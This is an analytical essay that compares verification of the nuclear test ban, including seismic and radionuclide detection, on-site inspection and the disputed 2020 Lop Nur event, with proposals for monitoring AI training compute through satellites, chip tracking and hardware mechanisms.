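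Sidney Drell, who had chaired the JASON study, told the same Senate hearings that the treaty could be effectively verified, meaning that the United States would detect, in time to respond, any testing that might undercut its security. He and Robinson could both be right about what instruments would miss, but they disagreed about whether it mattered. The JASON findings support Drell on American warheads, because they show how little the United States would gain from tests of a few pounds or a few tons. They are much less informative about what Russia, or a country with only a handful of past tests to learn from, could gain.

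## Verifying a ban on explosions of any size

The CTBT bans explosions far too small for distant instruments to detect. Its negotiators knew this and provided for both a worldwide network of monitoring stations and a right to inspect suspicious sites. The stations already work and reliably detect explosions down to about half a kiloton. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, so governments have no agreed way to prove or disprove an accusation of a smaller test.

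The treaty is a long way from entering into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization in Vienna, which runs the network, counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications (CTBTO (2026)). But the treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed.

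### The International Monitoring System

The treaty's protocol lists 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all. By February 2026 the organisation had certified 307 of them. They use four technologies:

| Technology | Stations planned | What they record | Tests they mainly cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 50 primary, 120 auxiliary | Waves in the ground | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the ocean | Under water |
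| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | 80, half of them also equipped for gases | Radioactive particles and gases | Any test that leaks |

Eleven stations are enough to monitor the oceans because sound travels through water with very little loss. Only the radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear. Fission produces radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with rock and can seep to the surface through cracks. Analysts use weather records to work out where the gas came from. But the most useful form, xenon-133, loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and factories that make medical isotopes also release it.

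Monitoring for underground tests starts with seismic stations. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the organisation's data centre processes their recordings. Software compares the average strength of the signal over a short window with its average over a longer one, and registers a detection when the ratio passes a set level. A second program looks for a single place and time that would explain detections at several stations. Analysts review the results and add events the software missed. About 60 percent of the events in the final bulletin start from the automatic list.

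The bulletin normally includes an event only if at least three primary stations detect it. Once the network is finished, every point on the continents will have at least three primary stations within 20 degrees (about 2,200 kilometres). Many of these stations are arrays of seismometers. In theory, an array of 16 can detect signals a quarter as strong as the weakest a single instrument can detect, though the gain is smaller in practice.

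### The smallest explosion the network can catch

The treaty's monitoring network was designed to detect a one-kiloton explosion anywhere on Earth. The organisation that runs it now claims it can detect explosions of about 500 tons, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield.

A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences was more optimistic in July 2002. It judged that the completed network could detect and identify a 100-ton test in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. Other kinds of rock could raise or lower that yield by a factor of ten. The panel also concluded that nobody could be confident of hiding a test of more than 1 or 2 kilotons. In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment had ruled out evasion only above 10 kilotons.

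Kitov provides a rough check on these figures for the region around Lop Nur, China's test site, where the data centre recorded more than 5,000 events between 2003 and 2025. Earthquakes should become steadily more common as magnitude falls, but below about magnitude 4.0 the bulletin contains fewer than this pattern predicts, so the standard methods are missing some. If the rock at Lop Nur carries seismic waves as well as the rock at Semipalatinsk, magnitude 4.0 corresponds to about 300 tons, which is closer to the organisation's claim than to the panel's estimate. The network still detects many weaker events, so this is not a strict lower limit.

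Seismologists can detect smaller events with waveform cross-correlation, which uses the recording of a known event as a template and searches the data for signals of the same shape. In computer-generated noise, the method can find a copy of a signal a tenth as strong as the noise. Kitov reports that it lowers the detection threshold by about a factor of ten, and that in trials it added 50 to 70 percent more events that met the data centre's own criteria. The hidden event has to be within several kilometres of the template event for a nearby station, or within tens of kilometres for a distant one. The method therefore works best at places with a long record of earthquakes or blasts, and much less well for a test at an entirely new site.

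### North Korea's six tests

North Korea has carried out the only declared nuclear tests of this century, and the network detected all six. The tests did not break the treaty, which North Korea never signed, but they show what the stations can do when a country tests. The table gives magnitudes from the data centre's bulletin and yields calculated from the two P-wave relations that Evernden and Marsh published for Semipalatinsk and Nevada. These relations are only a rough guide for Korean rock and small explosions.

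| Date | Magnitude | Yield with Semipalatinsk constants (kilotons) | Yield with Nevada constants (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 15 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 11 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 27 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 130 | 470 |

The estimates in the last two columns differ by a factor of almost four. Under a 150-kiloton cap, the 2017 test would be lawful by one estimate and three times the limit by the other. Under a ban on all explosions, it would be a violation by either estimate.

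American intelligence officials put the yield of North Korea's 2006 test below a kiloton. More than 20 seismic stations in the treaty's monitoring network recorded it, although the network was far from complete. Two weeks later a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site, evidence that the explosion was nuclear. The network detected no radioactive gas from the 2009 test, and it took 55 days to detect xenon from the 2013 test, at Takasaki in Japan.

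The case that North Korea's 2009 test was nuclear rested on a strong explosion signal from a known test site and on North Korea's own announcement. Producing that signal with conventional explosives would have meant moving more than a thousand tons of them into a tunnel unnoticed. The same reasoning cannot rule out conventional explosives for a 10-ton explosion, because miners routinely fire larger charges.

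### On-site inspection

Inspections are supposed to settle such cases. Under Article IV of the treaty, any member may request one based on data from the network, on its own satellite data and other legally obtained intelligence, or on both. The 51-member Executive Council then has 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members must vote in favour. The inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request.

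Up to 40 inspectors may search an area of no more than 1,000 square kilometres. They begin with flights over the area, photographs, radiation measurements and portable seismometers, which can register small aftershocks as the rock settles around a fresh cavity. They also test gas from the soil for xenon and for argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the rock and has a half-life of 35 days. If these methods point to a particular spot, the council can authorise drilling. The inspection ends after 25 days unless the inspectors go on to a second phase, and it can last at most 130 days in total. The host may restrict access to sensitive places but must offer other ways to show that it has complied.

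The requirement of 30 votes out of 51 replaces the yearly quotas that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not agree on. It protects governments from frivolous inspection requests, but a country with many supporters on the council might block a justified one. Inspectors also need to arrive quickly, because after six months less than 3 percent of any argon-37 remains, and almost none of the xenon. An inspection years after a very small test would depend on finding the exact spot and drilling into it for longer-lived residue.

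### How much detection is enough?

The Congressional Research Service distinguishes monitoring, a technical capability, from verification, a judgment that the capability is good enough to maintain security. Effective verification means being able to detect militarily or politically significant cheating in time to respond. Paul Nitze gave a well-known version of this standard in 1988, when the Reagan administration was defending its medium-range missile treaty before the Senate. He argued that verification would be effective even if monitors might miss a minor breach, as long as they would detect any militarily significant one early enough to deny the violator its benefit.

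Some critics of the CTBT have wanted monitors to be able to detect every violation. No instrument can do that when the limit is zero, so this standard would rule out every complete test ban, however good seismology becomes.

Whether a ban can be effectively verified depends partly on what a country could gain by cheating with tests too small to detect. The 2002 National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that adversaries "could not significantly advance their nuclear weapons capabilities" through undetected tests, according to a press release quoted by the Congressional Research Service. The panel reasoned that countries with enough experience to hide a test already had advanced weapons and would learn little from it, while countries with less experience could learn a great deal but could not hide the number and size of tests they would need.

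China fits this reasoning less well than the other powers. It has carried out 45 tests, against 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, so its designers have much less data. It also has the engineering skill to dig a cavity to hide a test. A second Academy panel considered both Russia and China in 2012 and still found the risk tolerable. It judged that neither was likely to deploy new types of strategic weapon outside its past test experience without several tests of more than a kiloton, which the network and American instruments would probably detect even if the tester tried to hide them. But China has less test experience, so a few hidden tests of some hundreds of tons might be worth more to it than to Russia, and neither panel claimed that such tests would be worth nothing.

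### The Senate vote of 1999

Bill Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to take it up and said that as a way to stop the spread of nuclear weapons it was "scarcely more than a sham". Democrats pressed for a debate through the summer of 1999. On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered one on short notice, and they accepted. Two committees held hearings in the first week of October.

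By then the treaty was clearly far short of the 67 votes it needed. Many senators on both sides wanted to postpone the vote, but the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent and several members refused to change it. On 13 October the treaty failed, with 48 votes for, 51 against and one senator voting present. Four Republicans voted for it and no Democrat voted against.

Both sides accepted that the network would miss very small explosions, but they disagreed, as Drell and Robinson had at the hearings, about whether that mattered. Supporters were willing to accept the gap below a kiloton in order to end larger tests elsewhere, while many opponents saw it as a reason to vote no. Richard Lugar, a Republican who had backed earlier arms treaties, said he had little confidence that the verification and enforcement provisions would dissuade other nations from testing.

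Senators also disagreed about who had to prove what. John Warner, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said the case for a permanent treaty "should be beyond any reasonable doubt". Supporters could meet the standard of effective verification with good evidence and a judgment about risk, but no one could meet Warner's standard for a zero-yield treaty.

Warner was talking about American warheads, and verification was only part of the reason the treaty failed. Much of the debate concerned the new programme for maintaining weapons without tests. Olympia Snowe, another Republican, said it would take years or decades to learn whether its methods were reliable. Six former defence secretaries warned that after 30 years without tests the country would depend on people who had never designed or tested a weapon. One of them, James Schlesinger, had told Nixon in 1974 that ending all tests would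 not do severe damage. The administration promised $45 billion over ten years for the programme and pointed to its right to leave the treaty, but this changed few minds.

The treaty went back to Helms's committee. George W. Bush opposed it and kept the moratorium on testing. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but his administration would not ask for a vote without the support of 67 senators, which it never had. His defence secretary, Robert Gates, said the United States probably should ratify if there were adequate verification measures.

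### Charges against Russia and China since 2019

In May 2019 Robert Ashley, director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said publicly that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard. Russia denied it. The State Department made the accusation more firmly in later reports and, according to the defence news site TWZ, repeated it in the April 2025 report. The accusation concerns supercritical experiments, whose nuclear yield may be no more than the equivalent of a few pounds of TNT. Seismic stations are of no use for monitoring explosions that small.

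Satellite photographs of a test site also do not show whether a country is breaking the ban, because legal experiments can require similar preparations. The United States carried out 28 subcritical experiments in Nevada between 1997 and August 2014, and Russia has reportedly held its own since 1998. These experiments involve tunnels, cables, conventional explosives and plutonium. To tell one from a banned test, a foreign analyst would have to know how the chain reaction behaved. The United States has not published the evidence behind its conclusion about Russia.

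The early charges against China were weaker. In August 2019 the State Department wrote that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", but it did not conclude that China had broken the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The April 2025 report did not mention the test that became the subject of the next dispute.

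On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said that the tests would not include nuclear explosions. But Trump's wording implied that other countries were testing, and in February 2026 officials explained what they believed those countries were doing.

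Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out "nuclear explosive tests". He said China had also prepared for tests "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activity. The only date he gave was 22 June 2020. He spoke the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired, and the text is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

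China's ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the charge that day. He accused Washington of hyping a Chinese nuclear threat, according to ThePrint. On 11 February a Foreign Ministry spokesman in Beijing said the United States was fabricating excuses to resume its own tests, Zhou (2026) reported in *Beijing refutes US nuclear test accusations*, published by the state newspaper China Daily.

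### What happened on 22 June 2020?

Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO in Vienna, answered DiNanno within hours. He said in the organisation's first statement that its network had detected no event that day "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, gave the technical details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. A station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*. He said it did not look like an earthquake or a mining blast.

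The station belongs to the international network, and Floyd confirmed the same day that it had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart at 9:18 universal time. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and "with this data alone" nobody could assess their cause with confidence. Floyd's two statements are compatible, because the first concerned identification and the second acknowledged detecting events too weak to identify.

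At magnitude 2.75, the event was tiny by the standards of nuclear testing. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) lists ten Chinese tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996, with magnitudes from 4.9 to 6.5. Even a magnitude 4.9 event produces about 140 times as much ground motion as one of magnitude 2.75.

American officials have not given a yield for the alleged test, as Liang, Kimball and Flatoff, in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, point out. The magnitude alone allows almost anything. With the Semipalatinsk constants, the yield in kilotons is

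log₁₀(yield) = (magnitude − 4.41) ÷ 0.80.

If a cavity has muffled the explosion, analysts first have to add back the lost signal, which is 0.7 magnitude units if the cavity weakened it by a factor of 5, 1.0 for a factor of 10 and 1.85 for a factor of 70. Kitov cites Soviet experiments with chemical explosives in which long, tunnel-like cavities weakened the signal by a factor of 5 to 10. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a factor of 70 for full decoupling at low frequencies.

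| Assumption about the explosion | Yield implied by magnitude 2.75 |
|---|---|
| In solid rock, no cavity | About 8 tons |
| In a tunnel-shaped cavity (signal 5 to 10 times weaker) | About 60 to 150 tons |
| Fully decoupled (signal 70 times weaker) | About 1,700 tons |

These estimates are extrapolated from much larger tests and may be several times too high or too low. Still, they show that DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" is possible if the Chinese used a cavity that muffled the blast well, and that about eight tons of conventional explosive might have produced much the same signal.

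Yeaw told the Geneva conference on 23 February that the signals indicated a single shot, unlike mining blasts, in which engineers set off many charges in sequence (Newsday). A single shot would make an ordinary mine blast less likely, but it would not rule out one large chemical charge. He based his judgment on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. This method is sound in principle, but for an event this small it relies on very weak signals from few stations.

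Yeaw's account of a single explosion is also hard to reconcile with Floyd's two events, which Floyd placed about 60 kilometres apart. If those coordinates are right, one explosion cannot have caused both signals. But seismologists often misplace events this weak by tens of kilometres, so the coordinates may not be reliable.

Kitov searched for the event with only the date from news reports. He ran the cross-correlation method on network data for 21 to 23 June 2020 over a wide area around Lop Nur and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one for that day, at magnitude 3.9 and more than an hour after the time Floyd gave. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industrial work. The events also came mainly from places already known for earthquakes or blasting. The paper is a preprint and no analyst had reviewed the automatic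 results, but it shows how many small events in the region go unrecorded. Any of them could look suspicious to someone searching for a test.

Detecting radioactive gas could have confirmed the suspected Chinese test in 2020. Kitov notes that vaporised material can escape through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers miss, and that only thick salt would reliably contain it. But a small, well-contained test may leak nothing, so the absence of gas would not have ruled out a Chinese test.

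Any evidence that would prove the charge is probably not seismic. DiNanno described Chinese intentions and preparations, which seismometers cannot record, so American officials presumably have other intelligence, but they have not published it. By 17 February, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

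The 2020 dispute resembles the one over Soviet tests in the 1980s. Seismologists knew that the Soviet explosions were nuclear but could not tell whether they exceeded 150 kilotons. In 2020 the yield did not matter legally, but seismologists could not tell whether a nuclear explosion had occurred. In both cases the data were consistent with either compliance or a violation, and officials reached the conclusion that fit their other beliefs about the rival. The zero limit had moved the range of doubt from around 150 kilotons to below about half a kiloton, where a violation matters much less.

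An accusation of secret testing may have consequences even if nobody can verify it. Yeaw said that testing on an "equal basis" meant responding to the standard set by China and Russia, not returning to the huge atmospheric explosions of the 1950s. If the American government takes that standard to include secret tests of hundreds of tons, it could justify similar tests of its own. In the 1980s, by contrast, the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the test limit but kept observing the limit itself.

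### Talks without inspectors

The treaty's procedures for disputed claims cannot be used until it enters into force, as Floyd pointed out in both statements. The Trump administration opposes the treaty, and China has not ratified it. Yeaw also complained that in talks with the United States, China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its Nevada site. Stations that close would do more to settle future charges than further study of the 2020 recording.

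By September 2026 the United States and China were talking quietly about China's growing arsenal, and the American side doubted China's compliance with the test ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 6 October, CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) cited a CNN report that they had discussed visits to American nuclear weapons laboratories and equivalent Chinese facilities, an idea China had raised first. Laboratory visits would not show what happened in a tunnel at Lop Nur, but they could be a first step, since the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 also began with an invitation to watch.

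On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives and released radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada site to learn how to detect decoupled tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*). If the Energy Department had not announced the experiment, a foreign seismologist who recorded a small, single explosion from a nuclear test site would have had much the same evidence that Yeaw had about China.

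On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

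## Training compute and what can be monitored

Lawmakers already use training compute, the number of operations that go into training an AI model, to decide which models need extra safety measures, and some draft treaties would cap it. An underground nuclear test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a training run produces no such signal. Outsiders can find most large data centres today, but they cannot yet reliably tell what the chips inside are computing or how many operations went into a particular model.

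### How chips and time add up to compute

A current AI model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers process data and adjust the parameters until the model performs well. Developers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Nearly all of it runs on specialised AI chips, and analysts often measure the others against Nvidia's H100.

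An estimate of training compute needs four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, work this out for a cluster of 16 H100s. Their paper is a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that far surpasses humans. An H100 can carry out 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation, the cluster achieves

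16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that speed it reaches 10²² FLOP (a 1 followed by 22 zeros) in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

The same chips working on 16-bit numbers would take twice as long to reach either figure. Drafters therefore have to say which operations count, just as the negotiators of the 1970s had to choose between magnitude and yield. The MIRI draft counts the operations carried out or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot lower the total by changing the number format.

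### Compute levels in law

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act (ai-act-law.eu copy), regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* says the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or reasonably foreseeing that it will. The developer also takes on heavier duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting serious incidents. It therefore has to act on the compute it plans to use, much as the 1990 protocol tied inspections to the planned yield of a test.

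California and New York have set the level ten times higher, covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both require the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

All three laws use compute as a trigger, not as a cap.

Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, writes that the EU level reflects the technology of 2023 and is already out of date. In April 2026 he expected tens of models to pass it within months. MLex reported earlier that France and Germany had pushed to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the level when technology makes this necessary,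 and lets it do so without reopening the law, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change. The 150-kiloton limit never changed either, but changing it would have required two rival governments to agree.

### Compute and yield compared

Training compute is more like a bomb's weight than its yield. Yield is the energy that does the damage, while compute is an input to a model whose capabilities also depend on the data and training methods. By 1961 Soviet designers were getting much more explosive force from a bomb of a given weight, and AI developers have likewise been getting more capable models from a given amount of compute.

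A newer model can be more capable without using more training compute. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5. Even so, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for its initial training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

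Developers divide a training run into two stages. In pre-training, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. In post-training, the developer trains it further, often by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Until recently, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more compute in post-training with good results.

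In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, a company spends $200 million on pre-training a model and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the company could match that model's overall performance with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The tenfold saving on pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the test used.

A legal threshold on training compute set between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 would have covered the older, weaker model and missed the newer one. That may have been a one-time reversal. Epoch AI calculated that post-training compute could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, because it would soon make up a large part of total training compute. Epoch expected GPT-6, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, to need more compute than GPT-4.5. Models trained with more compute still tend to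 be better, but compute is a poor way to rank two models of similar size.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a capability level that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to reach today will take 10²⁴ in about two years and 10²² in a little over six. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² FLOP in a week. The decline can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

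The bias that misled American seismologists was at least constant at each test site, so calibration shots could largely correct it. The error in judging a model by its training compute grows every year and differs between developers, who keep their best methods secret.

Developers and regulators also disagree about which operations to count. Some want to count only pre-training, while others would add post-training and the compute that a finished model uses to answer questions (*International Agreements on AI Safety*, 2025). Epoch AI asks whether, when a large model produces training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. Experiments are another large use of compute, and accounted for most of OpenAI's in 2024, according to media reports summarised in Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

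The choice matters most for companies that modify someone else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, regulators generally presume that a modification creates a new model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). In Epoch AI's example, $2 million of post-training on a $20 million model uses a tenth of the original compute, yet improves the model about as much as ten times the pre-training would. The presumption would not apply to that change, though the Commission can still judge individual cases.

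Compute used after training can also make a model more capable. Reasoning models work through a problem in many steps before answering, and the user can pay for more steps. No rule based on training compute covers this later use of compute. Scher and colleagues argue that once a company has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

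*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of possible monitoring and enforcement methods, cites work showing that models well below the legal thresholds can pose serious risks. Lowering the thresholds to catch them would disrupt much harmless academic and business work. The review concludes that regulators will have to keep adjusting any rule tied to training compute and eventually add tests of what models can do.

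Compute has two advantages over yield as a basis for limits. Weapon designers regularly missed their planned yields, but a developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, so accidental breaches should be rare. A large run also takes weeks or months, so a monitor who finds one in progress may be able to stop it.

### Detection: finding the chips

Distant seismometers detect forbidden nuclear tests, whereas a satellite photograph of a data centre shows only that somebody could carry out a large training run there. Owning a data centre is legal under every current law and most proposals. Detection in AI therefore mainly means finding all the places with enough chips for a large training run.

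*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), written for the Existential Risk Observatory, which is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, finds that satellites can reliably identify facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly the power demand of 10,000 H100s. The cooling equipment makes them recognisable, because a site of this size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water chillers. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out.

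A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a classifier to spot data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and colleagues reached a similar view to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, those with 1,000 are uncertain, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find.

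The table applies the formula for training compute to legal thresholds, assuming a 90-day run with 8-bit numbers, 50 percent utilisation and one kilowatt per chip, including cooling.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Power demand (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 130 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 13 |
| 10²⁷ | 130,000 | 130 |

Satellites would probably find a site large enough to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with three months of training. A site that could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the same time might look like any other commercial building. A developer that trains for longer needs fewer chips, and newer chips use less electricity for the same work.

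Electricity records are of limited use for monitoring AI training. A utility company would notice a 10-megawatt site drawing power steadily day and night, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and large hospitals do the same. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which use up to 500 megawatts. A 100-kilowatt cluster does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. Foreign monitors would also need the utility's cooperation to see its records, whereas any country with satellites can photograph another's data centres.

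Sales records cover more of the world's chips than photographs do. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it could place only 15 percent of the total in specific facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of the others, which would leave something like a million unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were as fast as H100s and were in one place, they could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months. Such a cluster would be hard to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a determined government could do it.

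New chips would be easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest features, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. Inspectors could in principle follow every chip from the factory to a declared data centre, but no international system for this exists, and China is building its own supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work if governments set it up, but they did not study how the United States and China would check each other's controls.

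A training run can also be spread over several sites, so finding each building may not reveal the whole run to monitors. OpenAI has already trained this way for commercial reasons. The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than a single cluster could supply. Limiting the size of each site therefore does not by itself limit the size of a run.

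### Identification: training or serving

Companies use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones for customers (inference), and the two uses look much the same from the ground or by satellite. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that one state cannot reliably learn the details of what another state's data centres are computing without that state's cooperation. They think even spying and hacking are unlikely to give steady access to all of this information. Monitors would have to get inside the data centres, or the owner would have to install equipment that the monitors trust.

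The speed of the connections between a data centre's chips is one clue to whether it can train large models. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange far more data than inference did. Inspectors could check the speed of the connections, or a treaty could require slow ones, so that a cluster could serve customers but not train a large model. This difference between training and inference may shrink, because developers now use a growing share of their compute for post-training by trial and error, which involves running the model repeatedly on practice tasks, much like serving it to customers.

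*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six kinds of evidence that could each show whether a state is complying. It considers uses of thousands of chips over several months.

- Security features inside the chip could record what it has been running.
- Devices on the network cables could copy the data that chips exchange, for comparison with what the owner has declared.
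- Sensors outside the chip could measure physical quantities such as power use.
- Protected channels would let employees report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Intelligence agencies could gather their own information.

Governments could use the last three methods with relatively little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The three technical methods still need a lot of research, and until it is done, a determined state could probably get around them. In a working paper issued before formal peer review, Baker and colleagues found a plausible way to address every obstacle they identified.

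Security features inside chips are the furthest along, since some leading chips already offer "confidential computing". This protects data while the chip works on it and can show an outside party which program is running. Harack and colleagues think it could support verification fairly soon. Adding new features would take years, because manufacturers would have to design new chips and replace those in use. Foreign governments would also find it hard to confirm that the features did nothing else, since nobody can check a finished chip's whole structure without destroying it.

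A separate device is easier for both sides to inspect. Harack and colleagues think engineers might build and install such devices after as little as several months of focused work, though they acknowledge many open questions about cost and time at large scale. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside world at the single connection it passes through. The record would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner was using the chips, but they would need other methods to decide whether that use was allowed and to find undeclared chips.

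Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not have been verified if governments had adopted them in 2025, but could be after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that most methods ready for use were a poor fit for treaties, and that most methods suited to treaties still needed research. In the same month, Harack (2026) wrote in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

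Inspectors with physical access could start sooner. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and colleagues propose starting with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras in data centres. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would then only need to check that the chips stayed off.

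### Measurement: how large was the run?

An outsider who knows how many chips a site has can calculate the most compute it could have supplied. If a monitor counts 10,000 H100s at a site that ran for 90 days, the chips could have carried out 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵. If the chips also spent half the time serving customers, the training run would be half as large.

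The highest of these figures is 13 times the lowest. By comparison, American officials in 1987 put the uncertainty of their seismic estimates at a factor of two in either direction. A monitor could not tell from the chip count alone whether a training run had exceeded 10²⁶, or even whether one had taken place. But if the count is right, the upper figure is a firm limit, so monitors could rule out any larger run at that site in those 90 days. Seismologists in the 1980s had no such firm limit on Soviet yields.

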